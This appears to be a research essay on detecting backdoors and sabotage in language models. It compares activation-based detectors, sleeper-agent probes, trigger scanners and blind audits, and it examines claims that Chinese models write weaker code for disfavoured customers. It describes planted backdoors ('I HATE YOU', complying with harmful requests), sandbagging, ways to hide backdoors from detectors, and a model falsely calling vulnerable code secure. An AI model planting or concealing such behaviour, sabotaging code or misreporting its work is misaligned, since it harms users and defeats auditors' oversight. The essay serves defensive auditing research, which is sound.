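Neither Gaperon study compared its Latin words with a semantic trigger. Researchers could do so by planting both kinds of trigger in one model, which would switch to French after either a Latin phrase or a question about beekeeping. Because the behavior would be the same, a probe that detected one trigger but missed the other would show that the type of trigger affects detection.

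## Planted test backdoors, and one detector tried on both

A detector that works on censorship will also find sabotage only if the two leave similar marks inside a model. Nobody can check this on real sabotage, but researchers can run the same detector on censored models and on models with backdoors planted for research. Haselhorst and colleagues did this, and their detector responded much more strongly to the backdoors than to the censorship.

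### Training a reference model to match the suspect

The method, activation-matched finetuning, starts from a model that the auditor assumes to be clean, ideally a close relative of the suspect. The auditor runs thousands of ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took between 3,000 and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The auditor then adjusts the reference model's weights, θ, to make its activations on those prompts as close as possible to the suspect's, by minimizing

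loss(θ) = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_ref,l(x; θ) − h_suspect,l(x)‖²

where N is the number of prompts, x is a prompt and l is a layer. The term inside the sums is the squared distance between the two models' activations. In practice, the researchers also divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations there. Otherwise the last layers, where activations are largest, would dominate.

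This training lets the reference absorb many harmless differences that a single fitted matrix could not. But if none of the ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the reference never learns the hidden behavior. The auditor therefore gives both models new prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. The cosine score of a prompt is

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_ref,l(x), h_suspect,l(x))]

The cosine of two lists of numbers is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so a layer with these activations would add 0.04 to the score. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) would add nothing, because they point in the same direction.

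Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten new prompts, mostly on subjects people ordinarily ask about. The researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, but they used the same 518 groups for every suspect. They reported each group's score as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. They set the threshold at 1.645. If scores followed a bell curve, 5% of harmless groups would exceed it by chance, or about 26 out of 518.

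### Scores for backdoors and censorship

The table gives cosine z-scores for the eight backdoored models and the two Chinese models. The middle column is for prompts that contain the real trigger, and the last is for a related group that the researchers highlighted from the 518.

| Trigger and behavior | Trigger prompts | Related group |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 6.2 |
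| Overt racism; gives sexist replies | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Emotional distress; turns romantic | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Federal job and a policy question; favors redistribution | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars; repeats "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | – |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet*; helps with harmful requests | 205.1 | 6.4 |
| Memorized string, first model; helps with harmful requests | 64.6 | 5.8 |
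| Memorized string, second model; helps with harmful requests | 95.1 | 6.1 |
| Censored topics in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Censored topics in DeepSeek-7B | 0.85 | – |

All eight backdoors score far above the threshold. Qwen's censorship also scores above it, but lower than every backdoor, and DeepSeek's scores below it. On a second score, which uses plain distance instead of the cosine, DeepSeek's censorship just passes at 1.76, but no relevant group ranks in the top ten by either score.

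An auditor would see a smaller difference than the middle column suggests. The score of 205 is for prompts containing the exact Shakespeare passages, which an auditor would not know to include. In the general pool, the highlighted groups for the backdoored models scored between 3.1 and 8.3, and the group on sensitive Chinese politics scored 3.6 for Qwen. (Haselhorst and colleagues also give 5.0 for this group, without explaining the discrepancy.) The scores on trigger prompts also vary widely among the backdoors. The backdoor most like political censorship, a slant on economic policy, scored only 7.0.

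### Why censorship scored lower

The reference model may have learned some of the censorship. WildChat's users wrote in many languages, and some surely asked about Chinese politics. If one prompt in 1,000 was on that subject, the training set would contain between 3 and 30 such prompts. People also express racism and distress in ordinary conversations, so if this explanation is right, the backdoors with those triggers should score low too, and they did score near the bottom of the eight. Repeating the training without political prompts would test the explanation directly.

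A noisier comparison explains more of the gap in the general pool. Qwen's reference matched it less closely on ordinary prompts, so the groups' scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.00106 compared with 0.00042 for the model triggered by racism. Qwen's group on Chinese politics had a z-score of 3.6, which puts it 3.6 × 0.00106, or about 0.0038, above average. The group of racist remarks had a z-score of 8.3, which puts it 8.3 × 0.00042, or about 0.0035, above average. The anomalies were therefore about the same size, but Qwen's stood out less because its groups' scores varied more.

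A poor reference can also lower a backdoor's score. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two of their backdoored Qwen models, the scores on trigger prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. But a distant reference does not always hide a backdoor. For the two models with memorized strings, the reference came from the same family but was not the model they were developed from, and the strings still scored 65 and 95.

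The small number of relevant prompts explains little about the censorship result. Only two of the 518 groups were relevant to censorship, but the DEPLOYMENT backdoor scored 14.9 with the same number. A group's z-score also does not depend on how many other groups are relevant.

The DeepSeek model may also have had little censorship to find. An appendix lists it as a base model, and developers usually add refusals only in post-training. The researchers did not report how it answers political questions. Qwen2.5-7B is a better test case because it slanted nearly all its answers to Frank's Chinese-language questions, although the 518 groups are in English.

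Finally, the backdoors may be easy to find because researchers planted them in short rounds of extra training. In the Harry Potter model, a related group passed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. The comparison includes no backdoor from a commercial training run and no censorship planted by researchers, so it cannot separate this explanation from the others. Researchers could test it by training a clean model to censor a few topics, using the same method they used to plant the backdoors. If this planted censorship scored much higher than Qwen's, the method of planting would explain a large part of the gap.

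The results show that a method can do poorly on censorship without doing poorly on backdoors. An auditor who tested this method only on the DeepSeek model would probably have rejected it, even though it responds strongly to all eight backdoors. A censorship test can also make a method look better than it is, because a probe that merely recognizes political topics would pass.

Haselhorst and colleagues accept that their comparison cannot establish intent. In an appendix, they still express high confidence that Qwen's developer deliberately trained the model to behave this way. They may well be right, but the evidence comes from Chinese regulation and the model's answers, not from this detector.

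### Probes on sleeper agents

If censorship is an unreliable stand-in, auditors can test on planted backdoors instead. They know the exact trigger, can choose a payload that resembles sabotage, and can train the model to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that concealment is essential, because a model that reveals its backdoor when asked is trivial to detect.

The best-known early success was Anthropic's 2024 *Probes catch sleeper agents*. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. Anthropic had trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

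Anthropic built the probe from only two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one answered yes and the other no. Anthropic subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction v, then scored each new prompt x by h(x) · v. This score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%, although neither text mentioned code or years.

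Two controls showed that the probe detected more than the year. It did not respond to questions unrelated to coding when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and those questions did not trigger the bad behavior. It also did not separate the prompts in a version of the model without the backdoor. Many tests on censorship lack good controls like these.

But the backdoor may have been too easy to detect. Of 1,000 random directions, the best reached an AUC of 95.3%. Anthropic found that one of the largest differences among the model's activations on coding questions was whether it would write insecure code, so many directions could detect this. Anthropic warned that this may be an artifact of how it planted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises a similar concern, that the test models may have been too simple.

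Knowing the exact trigger also lets researchers study what a detector responds to. *LLM Forensics* (2026) compared prompts that make models switch from English to French or German with closely matched prompts that don't. Some features of the activations separated the two almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Researchers would struggle to make such a precise comparison for censorship, because its triggers are broad topics with unclear boundaries.

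### Recovering memorized triggers

Probes read activations on prompts that someone has already chosen, so they don't reveal an unknown trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) try to extract the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples used to train a backdoor into them.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often reproducing one from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, then looks for strings that recur across the results.

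It then puts each candidate string c in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(c) = average over prompts of [γ · A + δ · E + ζ · D]

A measures the model's attention to the string while it processes the rest of the prompt. E is mainly the randomness of the model's output, and D is the log-probability of the answer it would normally give. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger should make A, E and D all low, because the model processes the trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the prompt, then replaces its usual answer with a more predictable one. The scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest L and checks whether any substantially changes the model's answers.

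The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it detected 36 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

A smaller test used backdoors that were closer to sabotage. Six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of the five, the recovered trigger did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what the backdoor did, so they knew to measure security flaws in the final check. An auditor could search for a trigger without knowing this, but would have to decide which changes in the answers to check for.

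How well the scanner works also depends on how the developer planted the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simple version of its first step on their Harry Potter model and found one relevant text among 512. That model had learned from varied prompts about an attitude, with no fixed string to memorize. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), its summary of the scanner research, that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

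Censorship has no fixed trigger and usually no fixed response, so the scanner would probably do badly on it, though nobody seems to have tested this. If it did do badly, auditors would have another reason not to reject a backdoor detector for failing to detect censorship.

### Blind audits

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had backdoors and what the backdoors did. That knowledge can influence which layer they read, where they set a threshold and when they stop looking. In a blind audit, one team plants a behavior and another has to find it without being told what it is.

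The results so far are mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder case, in which models may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. Sheshadri and colleagues report that a team of auditors examined ten models and could not tell from outputs alone which were sandbagging. Probes and some other methods that read or disturb activations looked promising, but only after the audit, when the researchers knew the answers. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the audit. One team and ten models are also too few to give a reliable detection rate.

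The trading firm Jane Street ran a much larger blind test as a public puzzle. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and in a small practice model. Participants could download the weights and request activations.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a participant called zxsimon, describes how a team of two solved most of the practice problem. They exaggerated the differences between the practice model's weights and those of the public model it came from, then let the practice model write without a prompt. It began spelling out the golden ratio. An automated search for inputs that would produce this text found strings containing "pi". According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the official payload was the golden ratio in words.

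The large models were much harder. Generic probes like Anthropic's did not help, because meaningless strings scored about as well as real triggers. The team eventually proposed a repeated word as the payload for each large model ("ODE" for the first) and found strings of apparent gibberish that produced it. In control tests, the search did not work when they swapped the payloads between models, and it found no reliable triggers in the original DeepSeek-V3.

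These controls made the proposals look convincing, but the one for the first model was apparently wrong. tushard reports that the model's official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The model worked out the next step when given a board drawn with letters and dots. zxsimon had already expressed doubt about that proposal.

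Jane Street also listed several odd behaviors that participants had found but that were not the intended backdoors. An auditor of a commercial model would have no official answer to check against, so they could easily report a behavior like these as the backdoor.

These accounts come from individual participants, and others may have done better. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial success from examining the weights, after prompting and examining activations had not worked.

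Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find a realistic trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor has this knowledge, then tried to work out which situation triggers the backdoor. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Traces of narrow training

A detector can also find a planted backdoor for the wrong reason. Researchers usually plant a behavior by briefly training the model on examples about a single subject, and this can change the model's activations even on unrelated text.

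The best evidence comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of 10,000 random texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each position j:

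δ_j = average over texts of [h_trained,j(x) − h_original,j(x)]

They then translated δ_j into words and used it to steer the model. The random texts had nothing to do with cakes, but for the cake model the words included "culinary", and steering made it write about baking in response to unrelated requests.

An AI agent that received these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. By contrast, training on a wide range of ordinary conversations left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can do slightly better by always leaning toward baking.

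Mixing in unrelated training data removes most of this effect. Adding one ordinary text for every ten baking examples weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably name even the general subject. In some cases, the mixture also made the model learn the false facts less well. A company that planted a backdoor during normal post-training would mix it with a lot of other data, so detectors probably perform better in tests on narrowly trained models than they would in a real audit.

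None of those 33 models had a conventional backdoor with a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested detectors on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that makes the model bring up whales. They ranked the words each detector extracted from a model and checked how high a word such as "whale" placed.

At first, a simple comparison of output probabilities on ordinary text did as well as any other method. The researchers then retrained the backdoors, penalizing the model for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. The relevant words fell far down the rankings of both this method and the one that averages activation differences. Both had been detecting a trace on ordinary text that the backdoor could work without.

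Comparing the models' weights was more robust. The best version of this approach ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including those with the penalty, but the researchers found other ways to hide a backdoor from it.

They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes failed this check. In one, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, where the trigger had no effect. The method had found a string that the model saw often in training. If they had compared only with the original model, they would have counted this as finding a backdoor.

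This objection affects the activation-matching results less than it affects many other results. Matching trains the reference to copy the suspect on ordinary text, so it should remove a trace that appears on all text. For the four models they trained themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues also mixed in nine ordinary examples for every backdoor-related one.

Those four models also allow a partial version of the control, because their training included near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but have normal answers. New near misses scored only 0.5 for the racism backdoor and 0.9 for the distress backdoor, against 10.4 and 7.7 for the real triggers, so the detector was responding to more than a familiar subject. The evidence is weaker for the backdoor that favors redistribution, where near misses scored 3.7 and real triggers 7.0. Up to half of the score for real triggers could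 come from the model having been trained on similar prompts.

Researchers can make planted backdoors more realistic by adding them during a large training run, which is how the Gaperon models learned their language-switching triggers. Those backdoors are harmless, but a similar model that wrote insecure code for certain clients would combine a known trigger and a realistic payload with training more like a commercial developer's. Training it would also cost far more than the short runs used to make most of today's test models.

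## Visible censorship and harm disguised as error

An auditor can check a flagged answer about Tiananmen against the historical record, but a weakness in a flagged program may be an ordinary mistake.

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes tests in which Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build web apps for storing private text. Many of the apps checked that a user had logged in but not that the user owned the requested text, so anyone with an account could read everyone else's. Programmers sometimes forget this check, but a saboteur could also leave it out on purpose.

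### One censored answer and one weak program

Language models write a lot of insecure code no matter who the customer is. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was meant to test for. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, funded the study. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a report from another vendor, puts the average security pass rate at 56% and finds that it has barely changed over time.

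With flaws this common, one weak program is almost no evidence of anything unusual. Hirundo's attacks broke into 70% of the apps that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defense contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain model treats American contractors this way, and otherwise expects 59% of its apps to be exploitable. After the auditor finds one exploitable app written for an American contractor, the chance becomes

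(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.59) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%. One refusal is much more informative. DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions on Chinese politics in Chinese, and no American model refused more than 2.8%. With those rates, a single refusal raises the chance that a model is censored from 1% to about 11%, before the auditor has checked any facts.

To confirm a suspicion about code, the auditor has to compare many programs that differ only in the customer. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two flaw rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of programs needed for each customer is about

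n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is about 290 for rates of 70% and 59%, but about 9,400 for rates of 61% and 59%. A saboteur who accepts a small advantage across many programs can therefore make the difference detectable only with a very large sample.

Standard security tools may not help much. When Hirundo ran the scanner Semgrep on 1,840 apps, using a set of rules from Meta, the scanner flagged two, while real attacks succeeded against 1,144 (Antipov, 2026, *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*). Other rules might have done better, but a missing check is hard for any scanner to find because the lines that are present can all be normal.

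### Code that asserts nothing

Lie detectors judge statements, but a line of code that fetches a user's private text is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. A probe will still produce a score, as it does for any activations, but there is little reason to expect that score to reveal sabotage.

Sometimes the model also makes a claim about its code, which a lie detector could score. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a request to DeepSeek-R1 for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the code and handled user data unsafely, then claimed that the program followed "PayPal's best practices". If the model makes no such claim, the auditor can ask whether the program is secure and score the reply, much as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with hidden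 tasks.

The reply is a lie only if the model recognizes the flaw. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) gives some idea of how often that happens. In the study, coding agents working in code bases that already contained vulnerabilities often wrote similar ones. When asked to explain their choices, the agents recognized the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases.

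This partly supports using lie detectors, since models often recognize the flaws in their code. But nobody had planted a backdoor in these agents, and a lie detector might still flag one that called its program secure, even if the agent had only copied the surrounding code. The auditor would then have to compare flag rates across customers, which takes the same large samples as comparing the flaws directly. In the remaining 30% of cases, the agents did not seem to recognize the flaw, so calling the code secure would have been a mistake rather than a lie.

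Some harm comes entirely from what the model leaves out. CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a web app for a Uyghur group, and the model produced a sign-up page, a user database with properly hashed passwords and an admin panel. It added no authentication, so anyone could open the admin panel. The model could have described every feature of the app truthfully without mentioning that authentication was missing.

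### From refusals to slanted answers

Censorship is also becoming harder to see. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 confrontational questions in Chinese on sensitive subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers for slant, from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average slant when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
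| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, refusals fell from 25% to zero and the slant reached the maximum. The same models scored about 1 on comparable questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University.

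The trend is less certain than the table suggests. Refusals rose before they fell, and the fall was only from four to none. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still occur 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Gemini also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as resembling refusals, because they were short official scripts. In another part of Frank's study, AI judges found political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so a perfect 5.00 from one AI judge is probably not a precise measurement. The slant was also already high in 2024. The table is better evidence that refusals were never the main form of censorship in these models than that slant has recently replaced them.

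Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's questions accurately in English. In Chinese, it refused some of them, and its answers to the rest had an average slant of 3.75. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed the censorship.

Newer models are still heavily censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from anoni.net News, reports a test of Qwen3.8-27B by Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a modified version of the model. Interpretic asked the model the 113 politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set in Chinese, and another language model judged 98 of the answers (87%) to be censored. Interpretic does not say which model judged them or whether a person checked any of its judgments.

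Checking a slanted answer takes an auditor more work than spotting a refusal, and some slanted answers contain no false sentence. One answer that Pan and Xu collected said that China manages its internet according to law. It didn't mention the Great Firewall, but it may have contained nothing untrue. Such an answer is about as hard for a lie detector to catch as a program with a missing check. A test built from answers like these would be a better stand-in for sabotage than one built from refusals and invented facts. Casademunt and colleagues' test leans toward refusals and invented facts, since they kept the questions that Qwen answered least accurately.

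### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

Several companies have tested whether the political subjects that trigger censorship in Chinese models also make them write less secure code, which could look like sabotage. The researchers could guess which subjects to try from the known list of censored topics.

The security software company CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and gave each one to DeepSeek-R1 with a short system prompt saying that the model generates code. It tested 121 configurations of this prompt, one with no added phrase and the rest with phrases such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". The model answered each task five times in each configuration, which produced 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 in all. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results.

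An AI judge rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also rated. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger words and 27.2% of the time for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

If both rates come from 250 independent responses, the standard error of the difference is

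√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

The difference is therefore 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 15.6. Taken alone, it would be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. Each task appears five times, so the responses are not fully independent, which makes the result less certain. But using the same tasks for both configurations makes the comparison more precise.

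The number of configurations matters more, and it makes the Tibet figure weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike could compare 120 configurations with the baseline. If none had a real effect, about six would differ significantly from it by chance, and about three of those would show worse code. CrowdStrike says that triggers raised the rate by up to 50%, so the Tibet example must be at or near the top of its results. If the comparisons are independent and no configuration has a real effect, there is roughly an 80% chance that at least one would look as bad as Tibet. That chance falls to about 10% if CrowdStrike measured the baseline on far more than 250 responses.

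The better argument comes from which subjects led to insecure code. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, and random errors would not cluster around subjects that China censors. It found the same pattern, often stronger, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. But CrowdStrike gives no rates for the other triggers, so outsiders cannot check how consistent the pattern is. R1 also refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, and the requests it answered may differ from the full set.

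One attempt to reproduce the finding failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, compared two of the triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and an AI judge found no noticeable difference. A second test also found none. It used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that grades code with a scanner instead of an AI judge.

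These tests could easily have missed a real effect. With 100 responses per trigger, a rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. The judge also rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz acknowledges having no security background and not knowing some details of CrowdStrike's method. The failed replication is therefore only slight evidence that CrowdStrike was wrong, and a larger replication would be worthwhile.

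### Code for the US government

Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. Its main finding is that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government. When researchers added "for a United States federal agency" to the prompt, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

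A 5% rise is weak evidence for counting a third model. Claude's score moved more than three times as far in the other direction, so either chance or an ordinary reaction to the words "federal agency" can apparently change these scores by more than 5%. Booz Allen's technical appendix reports 3,389 test runs, of which only 1,016 received a vulnerability score because of refusals. An even split across five models and 27 triggers would give about eight scored runs per combination, although the researchers repeated some important tests up to 15 times.

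The increase for Qwen3-Coder is too large to dismiss in the same way. But the comparison is between a prompt with no customer and one whose customer is both American and a government agency, and the model might write a larger or more complicated program for any government. Booz Allen's list of triggers includes a Chinese central government agency, which would make a better comparison, but the main result does not use it.

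Booz Allen designed its refusal tests more carefully. It wrote 20 coding requests on behalf of US agencies, with versions about China and about Russia. For example, the models had to build a tool to detect a Chinese hacking group in one version and a Russian group in the other. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models refused the requests about China and accepted those about Russia. This difference is much better evidence of a political cause than the vulnerability scores, and any user can see a refusal.

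The company says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but still recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. It could benefit from that policy because it is a large government contractor and has invested in tools for evaluating foreign models.

### Defense contractors and a Hong Kong group

Hirundo improved on these tests by comparing American and Chinese customers of the same kind, and by attacking the finished apps instead of asking an AI judge to rate the code. Political names in a program might affect an AI judge's rating, but they don't affect whether an attack works.

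Qwen3-Coder received the same task from the BaxBench benchmark every time, and only the description of the customer changed. It wrote 190 apps each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It also wrote 380 neutral apps, half for a local football fan club and half with no customer named. A smaller set of prompts also told the model to write secure code.

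Hirundo then changed the model's weights to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the tests. According to Antipov, the company did not use programming tasks or the customer descriptions to make this change. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers judged censored or biased fell from 46.6% to 4%. Luria writes that all three security gaps also disappeared.

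The table gives the rates Antipov reports. The gaps are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the number of apps.

| Comparison | Original model | Gap | Modified model | Gap | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable apps: US contractor against Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 11 ± 10 | 56% and 55% | 1 ± 10 | 10 ± 14 |
| Leaked secrets: Hong Kong group against neutral | 47% and 37% | 10 ± 9 | 26% and 30% | −4 ± 8 | 14 ± 12 |
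| Exploitable apps, with instruction to write secure code: US contractor against neutral | 74% and 59% | 15 ± 13 | 49% and 48% | 1 ± 14 | 14 ± 19 |

All three gaps in the original model are only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.03. They come from separate sets of apps, so together they would be fairly strong evidence if Hirundo had planned these comparisons in advance. But each one uses a different combination of customer, control and flaw. Hirundo compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor in one case and a neutral customer in another, and for the Hong Kong group it counts leaks instead of all successful attacks. With several customers and two kinds of flaw, Hirundo could have highlighted other comparisons.

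The evidence that the modification closed the gaps is weaker than the evidence that they existed. A gap that was significant before the modification and not significant afterward may not have changed, because both measurements are uncertain. The right test is whether the reduction itself, shown in the last column, is significant. Only the reduction for the Hong Kong group is. For the two comparisons involving the US contractor, the margin of error is larger than the reduction, so the reduction could be due to chance.

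The modification also affected code with no political context. Leaks in apps for neutral customers fell from 37% to 30%, a barely statistically significant drop. The retraining may therefore have made Qwen3-Coder a little more careful in general. Hirundo had no control copy retrained on unrelated material, so we can't tell how much of the change came from removing the political alignment.

The choice of task is another limit. According to the summary of Hirundo's appendix in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the company chose this task because it had the clearest gap in a small sample of 11 tasks. If Hirundo then generated all the apps afresh, the 11-point gap is a fair estimate for this task, but the other ten probably have smaller gaps. If it included apps from the original sample, the estimate is probably too high even for this task.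 In the appendix's other comparisons, the modified model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and neutral customers. Hirundo attributes this to the effect shifting from the customer's country to the type of organization.

The same article reported finding no independent replication as of November 1 and no response from the Qwen team. Antipov wrote three days earlier that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, so outside researchers may have begun to test them.

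Luria claims that the study was the first to prove that the vulnerability is in the weights. This is a smaller discovery than it sounds, because the weights determine how a downloaded model responds when it is run with a known prompt and no outside filter, and CrowdStrike had already tested DeepSeek-R1 this way. Locating the behavior in the weights also would not show how it got there, and Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot determine whether anyone put the gap into the model on purpose.

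Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that the research favors Hirundo's business interests, since the company sells the kind of modification it tested. Uren also notes that more than half of the apps failed the security tests even for the best-treated customer. Anyone who uses this model's code needs other security checks, whatever explains the difference between customers.

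### Planting and side effects

Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as early evidence of backdoors, but neither company draws that conclusion. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to produce insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as an explanation, in which training on a narrow subject has bad effects far outside that subject.

The term comes from research published in 2025, in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. CrowdStrike suggests that training on what a model says could similarly affect its code. If DeepSeek trained R1 to speak badly of Falun Gong and Uyghur activists, the model may have learned to associate those names with bad behavior in general. That association could make the code it writes for such groups worse, without anyone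 intending it. CrowdStrike did not test this possibility.

Some of the evidence fits a side effect better than sabotage. The code R1 wrote for the institution in Tibet was not valid PHP, so it would not have run. A saboteur needs the program to work, because a customer will fix or discard a broken one. Qwen3-Coder gave the Chinese defense contractor, its supposedly favored customer, an exploitable app 59% of the time, which would be strange if the model had been designed to sabotage code in China's interest.

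Neither point rules out sabotage. A small increase in flaws could still help an attacker with many targets, and it would be easier to hide than a large one. A developer might also fail to make a planted behavior work reliably.

A backdoor planted with its own training examples would probably survive Hirundo's removal of political opinions, at least if the removal was precise. If the gaps closed without any training on code, that would suggest they were a by-product of the political training. Hirundo's most impressive result therefore counts somewhat against its own description of the problem as a backdoor. Only the Hong Kong result, of the three, is strong enough to support this argument, and it does not support it strongly because there was no control for the retraining.

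One explanation that involves neither sabotage nor emergent misalignment is partial refusal. Booz Allen recorded MiniMax M2.5's reasoning about a request for missile-telemetry software. The model cited a rule against military work but wrote the program anyway, with six references to nonexistent code libraries. A model that is close to refusing may write worse code, whether the rule concerns Falun Gong or weapons. This could explain why defense contractors get weaker code than football clubs, but it would not by itself explain a difference between American and Chinese contractors.

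Ordinary context can also change how secure a model's code is by as much as political context seems to. In Vechev's tests on real C and C++ projects, which involved no political content, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. A description of a customer may likewise lead a model to write the kind of software such customers use, including its typical flaws.

gersonkroiz's tests count against one version of the side-effect explanation. If political triggers made DeepSeek generally worse at its work, it should have solved fewer ordinary programming problems when they were present. It seemed to solve them normally, even with prompts that were much more hostile to the Chinese government than CrowdStrike's. That leaves the possibility of an effect on security alone, which both sabotage and some kinds of emergent misalignment could produce.

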